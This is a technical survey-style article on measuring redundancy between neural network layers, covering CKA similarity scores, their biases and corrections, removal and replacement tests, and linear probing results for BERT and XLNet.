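# Task-Specific Redundancy and Representational Similarity Between Neural Network Layers

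## What it means to call a layer redundant

Layer redundancy is overlap among the layers, or processing steps, of a neural network. Some layers may hold the same information as others, repeat their work, or change their input so little that the network performs almost as well without them. Engineers look for redundant layers because deleting them reduces the computation needed to run a model. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, look for them because overlap makes it harder to say which layer does what.

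Most evidence about redundancy comes from two kinds of measurement. A similarity score compares the activations at two layers without reference to any task. A probe is a simple classifier trained to perform one task, such as tagging parts of speech, from a layer's activations. The two methods can lead to very different conclusions about the same pair of layers, and neither involves deleting any part of the network.

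### Representations and layer functions

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the field, write a network as a chain of functions,

$$f = f^{(L)} \circ f^{(L-1)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)},$$

where each $f^{(l)}$ is one layer. To obtain the representation at layer $l$, one runs $N$ inputs through the first $l$ layers and records the activations in a matrix, with one row per input and one column per neuron. BERT-base, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 768 neurons at each layer, so a text of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives a matrix of 1,000 rows and 768 columns.

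A layer's representation depends on every layer up to that point and on the set of inputs used to compute it. The layer function $f^{(l)}$ describes that layer alone and is also defined for inputs outside that set. Much of the confusion about redundancy comes from measuring representations and drawing conclusions about layer functions.

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, make this mistake easy. Each transformer layer combines attention, which moves information between tokens, with a feed-forward computation on each token separately. The layer computes an update and adds it to its own input:

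$$x_{\text{next}} = x + g(x)$$

Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and that output stays there unless a later layer deletes it. After layer 9 the stream contains the token's original embedding plus nine updates, eight of which were already present after layer 8, and this is partly why neighbouring representations resemble each other. If an update is a tenth as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output is still 0.995, but an update of that size can easily hold the answer to a yes-or-no question.

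The representations after two layers can be identical even when the layers compute different functions. Suppose layer 5 of a network determines whether a sentence is positive or negative and adds the result to the residual stream, and layer 6 adds zero on every input. The representations after layers 5 and 6 are then the same matrix, so every similarity score is at its maximum, and a probe that works on one works on the other. Yet deleting layer 6 changes nothing, while deleting layer 5 loses the answer. Comparing the two representations shows how much layer 6 changed the representation on these inputs, but not what layer 5 did.

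Real layers also depend on one another, which the artificial case leaves out. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured this dependence directly. For a layer $i$ followed by a layer $j$, they computed

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) - g_j(h),$$

the difference that layer $i$'s update makes to layer $j$'s update. If it is zero, layer $j$ computes the same thing whether or not layer $i$ ran. In seven open models released in 2023 and 2024, the average length of this difference for adjacent layers was between 0.52 and 0.80 times the length of layer $j$'s actual update, up from 0.30 to 0.43 at the earliest checkpoints. So deleting a layer takes away its own contribution and also alters what the later layers compute. Pairs with more similar representations did tend to show weaker dependence, but the rank correlation was as weak as −0.19 in one model, and Kim and Lim warn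 that high similarity need not mean two layers repeat the same computation.

### General and task-specific redundancy

The central distinction, between general and task-specific redundancy, comes from *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020), which studied BERT and a similar model, XLNet. The paper defines general redundancy as information in a pretrained model that is redundant regardless of the downstream task. It attributes this to models having more parameters than they need and to training choices that push different parts to learn similar things. Task-specific redundancy is redundancy for a given task.

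One study measured general redundancy between layers with CKA, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs. It presented the idea that high similarity indicates redundancy as a hypothesis. For task-specific redundancy, it trained a linear probe on each layer and an oracle probe on all the layers joined together. A layer counted as redundant for a task if its probe reached 99% of the oracle's performance.

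This is a slightly odd use of the word. A layer counts as redundant if it holds enough information for the task, so a layer with no information about the task is not redundant, even if removing it would not affect the network. The usage makes more sense given that Dalvi and colleagues wanted classifier features that take little compute to extract. If a probe on layer 3 matches the oracle, the features can be extracted without running the layers above it. The probe does not test whether the original network would still work without layer 3, or without layer 10.

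Dalvi and colleagues caution that, under their definition, layers that are redundant for a task need not be identical or represent the knowledge in a similar way. Two layers might encode part of speech along different directions, alongside different other content, and both match the oracle. Because of the residual stream, a probe on layer 7 may also succeed because layer 3 added the relevant information and no later layer deleted it, in which case layer 7 passes the test without having helped compute that information.

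### Four claims behind one word

"This layer is redundant" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own kind of test.

| Claim about the layer | Test | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Its representation resembles a neighbour's | CKA, or the cosine score between the layer's input and output | The inputs and the choice of score |
| The task is decodable from it as well as from the whole network | A linear probe on the layer, set against an oracle probe | The task and the kind of probe |
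| The network works without it | A removal test: skip the layer and measure the loss | The data and the measure of performance |
| Another layer can do its job | Replacement: copy another layer's weights into its place | The layer chosen as substitute, and the inputs |

The cosine score is one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, averaged over tokens. A low score means the layer barely changes the direction of its input.

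The last two claims are different, as two invented cases show. Suppose two layers have identical weights and the network needs the step they perform to happen twice. Either layer can replace the other perfectly, but removing one does damage. The network above runs perfectly well without its layer 6, which adds zero, but copying layer 5's weights into that slot may well break the network, because it would then add a sentiment result a second time.

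Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, separates these operations for real transformers. Replacement measures whether one layer can substitute for another, and deletion measures what a layer contributes where it stands. Interchange exchanges the positions of two layers, so both still run, and measures whether their order matters. Garcia scores replacement and interchange by how far the model's next-word probabilities move. Averaging the weights of two layers is a further operation, and it can severely damage even pairs that tolerate a swap. Garcia also notes that two layers could have very similar CKA scores and compute different functions that agree only on typical inputs.

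Stitching joins an earlier part of a network to a later part through a small trained map. It is closest to the claim about decodability, but uses the rest of the network in place of a newly trained classifier. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that, with an optimal predictor and no limit on the map, one representation stitches perfectly into another exactly when it holds all the information about the task that the other holds. A layer's input always stitches into its output, since the layer itself can serve as the map, but the output may not stitch into the input if the layer has discarded information.

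### Geometric, functional and informational redundancy

Later work has tried to put the different notions on a formal footing. Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Skip-It?*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, study when vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can skip layers. They treat the representations before and after a layer as random variables $X_{\ell-1}$ and $X_\ell$, write $Z$ for the task variable, and fix a small tolerance $\epsilon$. Their definitions are:

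- Geometric redundancy: $\mathbb{E}[\rho(X_{\ell-1}, X_\ell)] < \epsilon$, where $\rho$ is a distance such as cosine distance. With that choice, this is a low cosine score.
- Functional redundancy: $\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \mathbb{E}[Z \mid X_\ell] - \mathbb{E}[Z \mid X_{\ell-1}] \rVert^2\big] < \epsilon$. The best prediction of the task variable is nearly the same from either representation.
- Informational redundancy: $H(X_\ell \mid X_{\ell-1}) < \epsilon$, where $H$ is conditional entropy. Anyone who knows the earlier representation can almost determine the later one.

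A fourth notion, proximal redundancy, is a variant of the geometric one that requires the distance to fall below a threshold with high probability rather than on average.

Hartman and colleagues say that a small change in representation does not guarantee a small change in performance. Their first theorem gives conditions under which it does. The theorem assumes that the representations are scaled to length one, so that squared distance is exactly twice the cosine distance. It also assumes that the expected value of $Z$ given both representations changes by at most $\alpha$ times any change in the later one and $\beta$ times any change in the earlier one (a Lipschitz condition). Under these assumptions, if the average cosine distance is below $\epsilon/2$, the functional difference is below $2(\alpha^2 + \beta^2)\epsilon$.

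How informative the bound is depends on the constants. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the bound is 0.04, which is informative for a label that is either 0 or 1. With $\alpha = \beta = 10$, it is 4, which is uninformative because the squared difference between two predictions of such a label can never exceed 1. Tasks that depend on a small feature of the representation have large constants.

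Hartman and colleagues found that skipping layers sometimes lowers performance even when the geometric measure suggests they are redundant. They let image tokens bypass the first four layers of several models and tested the models on questions about text and documents. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B (2024), the cosine distance between adjacent image representations at layer 4 was only 0.007, but accuracy fell from 0.703 to 0.540. In LLaVA 1.5 13B (2023), the distance was larger, at 0.019, but accuracy fell only from 0.692 to 0.678. This is not quite a fair test of the measure, since the distance covers one step and the bypass covers four. Hartman and colleagues also consider how much attention passes between image and text before judging a layer safe to skip.

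Informational redundancy is of little use for comparing layers, as the paper acknowledges, because a layer computes its output deterministically from its input, so the earlier representation always determines the later one. The definition is more useful for comparing tokens. Functional redundancy has a less obvious problem for the same reason. Its definition uses the best possible predictor from each representation, and the best possible predictor from a layer's input could carry out the layer's computation itself. A layer therefore counts as perfectly redundant if it discards nothing about the task, even when its computation is difficult and necessary.

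Limiting the predictor avoids this. If only linear classifiers are allowed, making tangled information linearly decodable counts as a gain. Almudévar and Ortega base their practical measures on this idea, which they call usable information, meaning the information that a stated family of predictors can extract.

Terminology varies across the original papers. Klabunde and colleagues use "functional similarity" for agreement between the outputs of whole models. Almudévar and Ortega use it for two representations that hold the same information about a task. They also define "representational similarity" as holding the same information about the input, and prove that this guarantees functional similarity on every task that the input determines, but that the converse is false. A CKA score of 0.98, for example, does not provide that guarantee, because CKA compares geometry and the task information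 may lie in the small remaining difference.

### Pruning and interpretation

People who prune models by deleting layers to save computation need to know that the network works without those layers on the tasks the smaller model will do. Many pruning methods instead rank layers by similarity. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a paper on transformers that reconstruct 3D scenes from images, notes that studies of language models often find more redundancy in the middle-to-late layers, and that similarity patterns in image models vary with architecture and training. It adds that similarity alone does not establish functional redundancy.

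Even the result of a direct removal test holds only for the data and objective used. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of choosing seven layers to remove from Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model from Meta. When they chose the layers whose individual removal raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) least on web pages, average perplexity on three text collections rose from 10.27 to 21.02. When they chose layers by the effect on commonsense questions, it rose to 166.25. They conclude that redundancy depends on the combination of model, objective and data, and is not a fixed property of the trained network.

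Conclusions about what a layer contributes also depend on how the model is tested. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When they scored the models by the probabilities given to the answer options, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the models had to write out their answers, removing middle and deeper layers also caused large drops in performance.

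## Measuring similarity between layers with CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the standard score for comparing the representations at two layers. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for neural networks. CKA compares the similarities between pairs of inputs at each layer rather than matching individual neurons, because two layers can have different widths and their neurons have no natural pairing. The score is high if sentences that lie close together at layer 5 are also close together at layer 9, and sentences that lie far apart at layer 5 are also far apart at layer 9.

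### Computing the score

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose $n$ inputs and give both layers the same ones in the same order.
2. Run the network and record the representations at the two layers as matrices $X$ and $Y$.
3. Centre the columns by subtracting from each neuron's activations their mean over the inputs.
4. Compute linear CKA:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

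5. Repeat for every pair of layers and draw the scores as a coloured grid, the CKA map. Within one network the map is symmetric, with ones on the diagonal.

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator looks like a comparison of neurons, but it equals

$$\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2 = \langle \mathrm{vec}(XX^\top), \mathrm{vec}(YY^\top)\rangle ,$$

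where "vec" means writing a matrix out as one long list. Entry $(i,j)$ of $XX^\top$ is the dot product between inputs $i$ and $j$ at the first layer. So CKA is the cosine similarity between two tables, each of which records how similar every input is to every other. One can replace the dot product with another similarity function (a kernel), such as one that emphasises close pairs. Kornblith and colleagues found that this made little difference in most of their experiments, and linear CKA became the default.

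In step 2, the choice of where to record activations can affect the results. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten translation transformers from different random starting weights. For each sublayer in one network, they looked for the most similar sublayer in another and counted how often it was the corresponding one. Linear CKA found the corresponding sublayer 95.6% of the time when they recorded activations after a scaling step inside the sublayer, but only 73.6% of the time when they recorded the residual stream after the sublayer's addition. Most studies of layer redundancy use the second location.

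For language models, one must also choose whether each row represents a single token or the average over a whole text. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), a paper on compressing language models by merging layers, tried both. The better choice varied by model, so neither seems safe as a default. In Mistral-7B (2023), 5% of token positions held 68.4% of the variance across positions, and averaging removed much of what distinguished the layers. Profiling the layers with individual tokens gave a compressed model with a perplexity of 29.86, compared with 32.16 for averaging. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B (both 2024), the variance was spread more evenly, and averaging gave lower perplexity than individual tokens (26.65 against 36.83 for Qwen, and 35.25 against 41.20 for Llama).

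### Differences that do not affect the score

Rotating a representation leaves its CKA scores unchanged. A rotation multiplies $X$ by a matrix $Q$ with $QQ^\top = I$, so the table of dot products becomes $XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. The same argument covers reflections and reorderings of the neurons. Multiplying every activation by one constant scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor, and centring removes any constant shift.

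These invariances are useful for comparing geometry, but they prevent CKA from showing which neurons do what. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, some with an extra objective that made neurons specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. Average CKA was 0.976 both among ordinary networks and between ordinary and specialised ones. However, a measure of how the neurons were organised fell from 0.958 to 0.502, and the specialised networks were somewhat less accurate on heavily blurred digits (28.2% against 31.8%). Bertram and colleagues conclude that such results limit the claims CKA can support but do not invalidate it.

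Some researchers wanted a much broader invariance, in which no invertible linear map would change the score. According to Klabunde and colleagues, they argued that the next layer can undo any such map, so the map need not change what the network does. Kornblith and colleagues rejected this for two reasons.

The first is a theorem. Suppose a score $s$ does not change when an invertible matrix multiplies its first argument, and suppose $X$ and $Y$ both have rank $n$, which requires at least as many neurons as inputs. Then some invertible $A$ satisfies $XA = Y$, so for any third representation $Z$,

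$$s(X,Z) = s(XA,Z) = s(Y,Z).$$

Every full-rank representation therefore gets the same score. With 500 sentences and the 768 neurons of a BERT-base layer, a trained layer would score the same as random numbers.

Their second reason is that scale carries information. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks trained from different starting weights develop similar high-variance directions. A score invariant to every invertible linear map gives those directions no more weight than directions in which the activations hardly vary.

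Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that the theorem does not apply when there are more inputs than neurons, and they see no reason to dismiss the broader invariance in every setting. Their point matters for redundancy because a linear probe with no penalty on its weights has exactly this invariance. Whatever it can read from $X$, it can also read from $XA$.

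Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is the best-known score of this kind. It finds the pair of directions, one in each representation, whose values correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations (or their squares). Orthogonal Procrustes analysis finds the rotation that brings one representation closest to the other and measures the remaining distance, so like CKA it is sensitive to stretching. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that a high linear CKA implies a high Procrustes similarity once both representations have the same overall size. In a layer-matching test on ten small image networks, Kornblith and colleagues found the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time with linear CKA and 10.6% of the time with mean squared CCA. This result did much to establish CKA, but in the residual stream of their transformers CCA did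 better, with 95.2% of layers matched correctly compared with 73.6% for linear CKA.

### An example with four inputs

Take four inputs and two patterns across them, $t = (1,1,-1,-1)$ and $a = (1,-1,1,-1)$. Let one layer have the representation $X = [t, a]$ and another $Y = [t, 3a]$, each with two neurons. Both patterns already have mean zero, and they are at right angles to each other, so

$$X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&12\end{pmatrix},\quad X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&36\end{pmatrix}$$

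and

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{16+144}{\sqrt{32}\,\sqrt{1312}} \approx 0.78.$$

The inputs form a square at the first layer and a tall rectangle at the second. In $X$, input 1 is equally far from inputs 2 and 3, whereas in $Y$ it is three times as far from input 2 as from input 3. This difference in geometry doesn't affect what an unregularised linear probe can predict. The probe can predict $t$ from the first neuron in both cases, and $a$ from the second neuron, with a third of the weight for $Y$. CCA gives a perfect score of 1, and a Procrustes similarity that adjusts for overall size gives about 0.89.

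If we remove $t$ from the second layer, leaving $Z = [3a]$, a probe for $t$ can do no better than guess from $Z$, but the CKA between $Y$ and $Z$ is 0.994. Removing the pattern that the task needs therefore lowers CKA by less than 0.01, while stretching $a$, which doesn't affect the task, lowered it by 0.22.

The reason is visible when one writes CKA in terms of principal components. Let $u_i$ be the principal patterns across inputs in $X$, with $\lambda_i$ the sum of squares along each, and let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same for $Y$. Kornblith and colleagues show that

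$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}.$$

Linear CKA weights each pattern in proportion to its variance, regardless of how useful the pattern is for any task. In $Y$, the variance is 4 for $t$ and 36 for $a$, so $t$ hardly affects the score. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) accordingly uses linear CKA only to describe global geometry and warns against treating it as a direct proxy for task equivalence. However, one can also interpret the score as an average over many decoding tasks.

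### Moving a subset of the inputs

Davari and colleagues proved how far CKA can fall when part of a representation moves. Start with a centred representation $X$. Keep a subset $S$ of its points in place and move all the others a distance $c$ in one direction $v$. Call the result $X_{S,v,c}$, and let $\rho$ be the share of points that stay. As the distance grows,

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA}(X, X_{S,v,c}) = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}[\lVert x\rVert^2]}\cdot\sqrt{\dim_{PR}(X)}.$$

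- The factor $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is the number of points that stay divided by the number that move. It is tiny if almost everything moves.
- The middle fraction is the squared length of the staying points' mean, divided by the average squared length of all points. It is large if the two groups were already far apart and near zero if they were mixed together. It is also small when only a few points move, because the mean of nearly all the points in a centred representation is close to zero.
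- The participation ratio, $\dim_{PR}(X) = (\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, estimates how many dimensions the representation effectively uses. It lies between 1 and the number of neurons, and in trained networks it is usually far below the number of neurons.

The limit does not depend on the direction $v$. Once the move is large, nearly all the variance in the new representation lies between the points that moved and the points that did not, so CKA in effect compares $X$ with a single yes-or-no column recording which points moved. In the four-input example, moving inputs 3 and 4 away from inputs 1 and 2 gives a limit of $1 \times \tfrac12 \times \sqrt2 \approx 0.71$. The limit is much lower for a single outlier. If one point of average length moves away from 9,999 others and the effective dimension is 100, CKA falls to about 0.001.

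Such a move need not change the network's output. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to $v$, that layer computes exactly what it did before. *Contravariance Theory* proves a related result, that pairs of networks can compute the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero.

To test the theorem, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a cube in 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 from a second cube beside it, then moved the second cube away in a random direction. CKA between the original and moved sets of points soon fell below 0.2, even though the distances within each cube did not change and the cubes remained separate. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11 for this set-up. They then used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and took its representations of 10,000 images from just before the output. Moving one class away from the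 boundaries between classes lowered CKA towards zero, even though one linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image also lowered CKA sharply, though the image had to be moved much further.

In their last experiment, they changed whole CKA maps by retraining a CIFAR-10 network to keep its outputs the same while bringing its map close to a chosen target. Accuracy went from 85.9% in the original network to 85.5% when they raised the similarity between all layers, and to 85.4% when they lowered it. They also produced maps in the shape of a Christmas tree and a sword, at similar accuracy. On corrupted images, which the networks had not trained on, average accuracy was 66.0% for the original and between 65.5% and 66.0% for the versions with raised or lowered similarity.

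Moving a subset of inputs can raise CKA as well as lower it. If the same few inputs lie far from the rest at two layers, both representations mostly reflect whether an input belongs to that group, and the score approaches 1. A few dominant inputs can produce whole blocks of similar layers in a similarity map in the same way. Davari and colleagues trained a network to raise its CKA scores without specifying how, and found that a group of images from one class had moved far away from the others at the last hidden layer.

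They say they do not intend to cast doubt on CKA or on work that used it, and that many applications may never encounter some of the problematic transformations. They call for caution, especially when nobody knows or controls how a model was trained, as with downloaded models, and for using several measures together. This position seems right as far as the maps go, since producing them took deliberate optimisation, which sometimes reduced accuracy. In a vision transformer, pushing all the similarities down reduced it from 88.7% to 85.2%.

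Extreme activations do occur in ordinary language models, however. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but at most 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B, both from 2024. At the depths where models had such large activations, one or two principal components accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance, so a CKA score between two such layers mostly compares one or two directions. Removing the extreme neurons and computing the map again shows whether they account for the similarity. *LastOPD* (2026) does this when comparing student and teacher models, leaving out the 1% of neurons with the largest average activations. In its five models, the largest average activation was between 32 and 83 times the median.

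Noise unrelated to the task can also lower the CKA score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) adds strong noise in many extra dimensions to one of two otherwise identical representations. If the original representation has rank $k$ and there are $P$ inputs, CKA falls to the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$ or lower, which is about 0.1 for $k = 10$ and $P = 1{,}000$.

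### Too few inputs

CKA is biased upwards when there are many neurons and few inputs. The matrices $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ have large positive diagonal entries because every input is similar to itself. With many neurons and unrelated random activations, the other entries are small by comparison, so both matrices resemble the identity matrix and therefore each other.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with random matrices. They held one matrix at 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns and varied the other from 10 to 250,000 columns. The ordinary score rose with the number of columns, although the matrices had nothing in common. For two random matrices with $d$ columns each, an approximation in their paper simplifies to

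$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{d+n+1}.$$

This gives the following scores for layers with no relationship at all:

| Number of inputs | 768 neurons per layer | 4,096 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Real activations usually vary in fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons, which makes the bias smaller than in the table. But tokens from the same text are not independent, so the bias with 10,000 tokens may be as large as with far fewer independent inputs.

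The published correction, debiased CKA, replaces each of the three terms in the CKA formula with an unbiased estimate. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the two tables of dot products with their diagonals set to zero, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of ones. The estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) - \frac{2\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1}{n-2} + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right].$$

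The denominator uses the same formula, applied to each table paired with itself. Unlike the ordinary score, debiased CKA can be negative, and it is close to zero for unrelated representations.

Shuffling the rows of one matrix, so that its inputs no longer match those of the other, reveals the bias. Murphy and colleagues did this when comparing image networks with recordings of human brain activity. With magnetic recordings, ordinary CKA was the same whether or not the images matched, while debiased CKA was zero after shuffling. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that in language models, adding noise or breaking the correspondence between inputs even raised ordinary CKA, but did not raise debiased CKA.

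Debiasing assumes that all the neurons were recorded. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is too low when the recording covers only a sample of them, and they provide a corrected estimator. If both representations have effective dimension $\gamma$ and the recording covers $Q$ neurons from each, the score shrinks by a factor of about $1/(1+(\gamma-1)/Q)$. Two perfectly aligned representations with $\gamma = 300$ and $Q = 200$ would score only 0.40. The problem is most serious for brain recordings, but it also affects anyone who keeps a random subset of neurons to save memory.

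A more general correction works for any similarity score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the rows of one representation many times (200 in their synthetic tests), compute the score each time, and take a threshold $\tau$ near the 95th percentile of these scores and the observed one. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right),$$

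so a result that chance could easily produce becomes zero and a perfect score remains 1. They also address the habit of searching all pairs of layers and reporting the highest score, which tends to be higher for deeper networks because there are more pairs to search. Their remedy is to repeat the whole search on each shuffled version, using the same shuffle for every layer, and to calibrate the maximum.

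Researchers still disagree about how to calibrate a maximum. Gröger and colleagues studied whether larger language models are more similar to vision models. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they concluded that much of the apparent convergence was an artefact. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating a maximum can remove a real trend, because the chance level grows with the effective dimension of the representations. For one family of models, calibration changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its sign. Fixing the pair of layers in advance avoids the dispute, and is easy when the question is whether two particular layers are redundant.

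### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two layers of the same network will almost always pass a shuffling test because both respond to the same inputs. Two photographs with nearly identical pixels are likely to produce similar activations at almost any early layer, even in a network with random weights. Some of the similarity between layers therefore comes from the inputs and is little evidence of what either layer has learned.

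*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first layers of two image networks with random weights had a CKA of 0.99. The first layers of a trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of only 0.95, although they should have more in common. Both figures come from 20 images, so the small-sample bias may also have contributed. Davari and colleagues also found high CKA between the early layers of a normally trained network and those of an untrained network and one trained on random labels, even though the layers had visibly different filters and linear probes on them differed in accuracy.

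The correction that Cui and colleagues propose is a regression. Let $K_0$ be the table of similarities between the raw inputs and $K$ the table at some layer. They find the multiple of $K_0$ that best fits $K$ and subtract it:

$$dK = K - \hat\alpha K_0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\langle \mathrm{vec}(K_0), \mathrm{vec}(K)\rangle}{\langle \mathrm{vec}(K_0), \mathrm{vec}(K_0)\rangle}.$$

A valid table of dot products cannot have negative eigenvalues, so they set any in the result to zero and rescale the rest. They then compute CKA on the corrected tables. The new score is still invariant to rotation and uniform scaling. As expected, the trained pair in the example above scored higher (0.72) than the random networks (0.43).

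A larger test compared 50 pairs of random networks with 50 pairs of networks trained on two different image collections. Ordinary CKA distinguished an average of 24% of the trained pairs from the random ones across blocks, while the corrected score distinguished 50%. In the third and fourth blocks, the corrected score identified every trained pair and ordinary CKA identified none. Neither score distinguished the trained pairs in the deeper blocks, perhaps because the two collections contain different classes of images.

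The correction assumes that input similarity has a linear, additive effect on the similarities at each layer, which Cui and colleagues checked and found to hold in general. Deciding what to subtract is harder. In a transformer, one could use the similarities between token embeddings as $K_0$, but neighbouring layers would still be similar because they share earlier updates through the residual stream. The correction may also remove similarity that matters for a task if the task depends on a feature that is already plain in the input.

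### Checks before trusting a CKA map

- Record the same tokens at the same point in every layer, and see whether the map changes between individual tokens and averages over texts.
- Use many more inputs than neurons, and compute debiased CKA from all the neurons.
- Shuffle the rows of one representation. The debiased score should fall to about zero.
- Remove the most extreme inputs and neurons, then draw the map again.
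- Draw the map for an untrained network of the same design on the same inputs, or subtract the input similarities.
- Choose the pairs of layers before looking at the map, or calibrate the search as well as the score.
- Repeat the comparison on a second set of inputs and with a second measure, such as Procrustes.

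## Probing layers for task information

CKA uses no labels, so a high score doesn't show whether two layers share the information that a particular task needs. Probes test for that information directly. If a probe trained on a layer's activations predicts the label well on new inputs, the label is decodable from that layer.

### One probe per layer and one for all layers

Dalvi and colleagues probed BERT-base and XLNet-base. They counted 13 layers in each model: the input embeddings and twelve transformer layers. Their linear probes have the form $p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the vector of activations and $W$ has one row of weights for each label. The vector $h$ has 768 entries for a single layer and 9,984 for the oracle probe, which uses all 13 layers concatenated. A layer passes if its probe reaches 99% of the oracle's score.

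The study covers eleven tasks. Four assign a label to each word: part-of-speech tagging, semantic tagging, chunking (dividing a sentence into short phrases) and CCG supertagging, which uses 1,272 detailed grammatical categories. The other seven concern whole sentences or sentence pairs and come from GLUE, a collection of language tests. The smallest of these, RTE, involves deciding whether one passage implies another.

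The table shows how many layers pass in each model, counted from the scores Dalvi and colleagues published. The last column is the standard error of the BERT oracle's accuracy, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, for accuracy $p$ on $n$ test items.

| Task | BERT oracle (%) | BERT layers passing | XLNet layers passing | Test items | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 95.2 | 11 | 9 | 47,344 | 0.1 |
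| Semantic tags | 92.0 | 11 | 9 | 226,426 | 0.1 |
| CCG supertags | 90.1 | 9 | 10 | 55,353 | 0.1 |
| Chunking | 94.6 | 8 | 7 | 47,372 | 0.1 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 90.6 | 5 | 6 | 872 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 86.0 | 2 | 5 | 408 | 1.7 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 81.7 | 2 | 6 | 9,815 | 0.4 |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 90.2 | 2 | 6 | 5,463 | 0.4 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 91.2 | 2 | 8 | 40,430 | 0.1 |
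| Implication (RTE) | 69.3 | 0 | 3 | 277 | 2.8 |
| Similarity rating (STS-B) | 89.7 | 2 | 4 | 1,500 | not an accuracy |

In BERT, part of speech could be decoded from layer 2 onwards almost as well as from the whole network. For most of the sentence-level tasks, only layers 11 and 12 came that close, and for RTE no layer did. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that basic grammatical information is spread across the network, while sentence-level tasks need long-range context that only the higher layers have.

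Their CKA results for the same models differ considerably from the probing results. They computed CKA on about 44,000 words, enough to make the small-sample bias minor. Adjacent layers were very similar, especially low in the network, except for the last pair, layers 11 and 12. But in BERT, probe accuracy on CCG supertags rose from 78.9% to 86.6% between layers 1 and 2, despite their high CKA similarity, and fell only from 90.9% to 90.2% between layers 11 and 12. The two methods agree better on the last pair in XLNet, where CCG accuracy fell from 90.2% to 86.0%.

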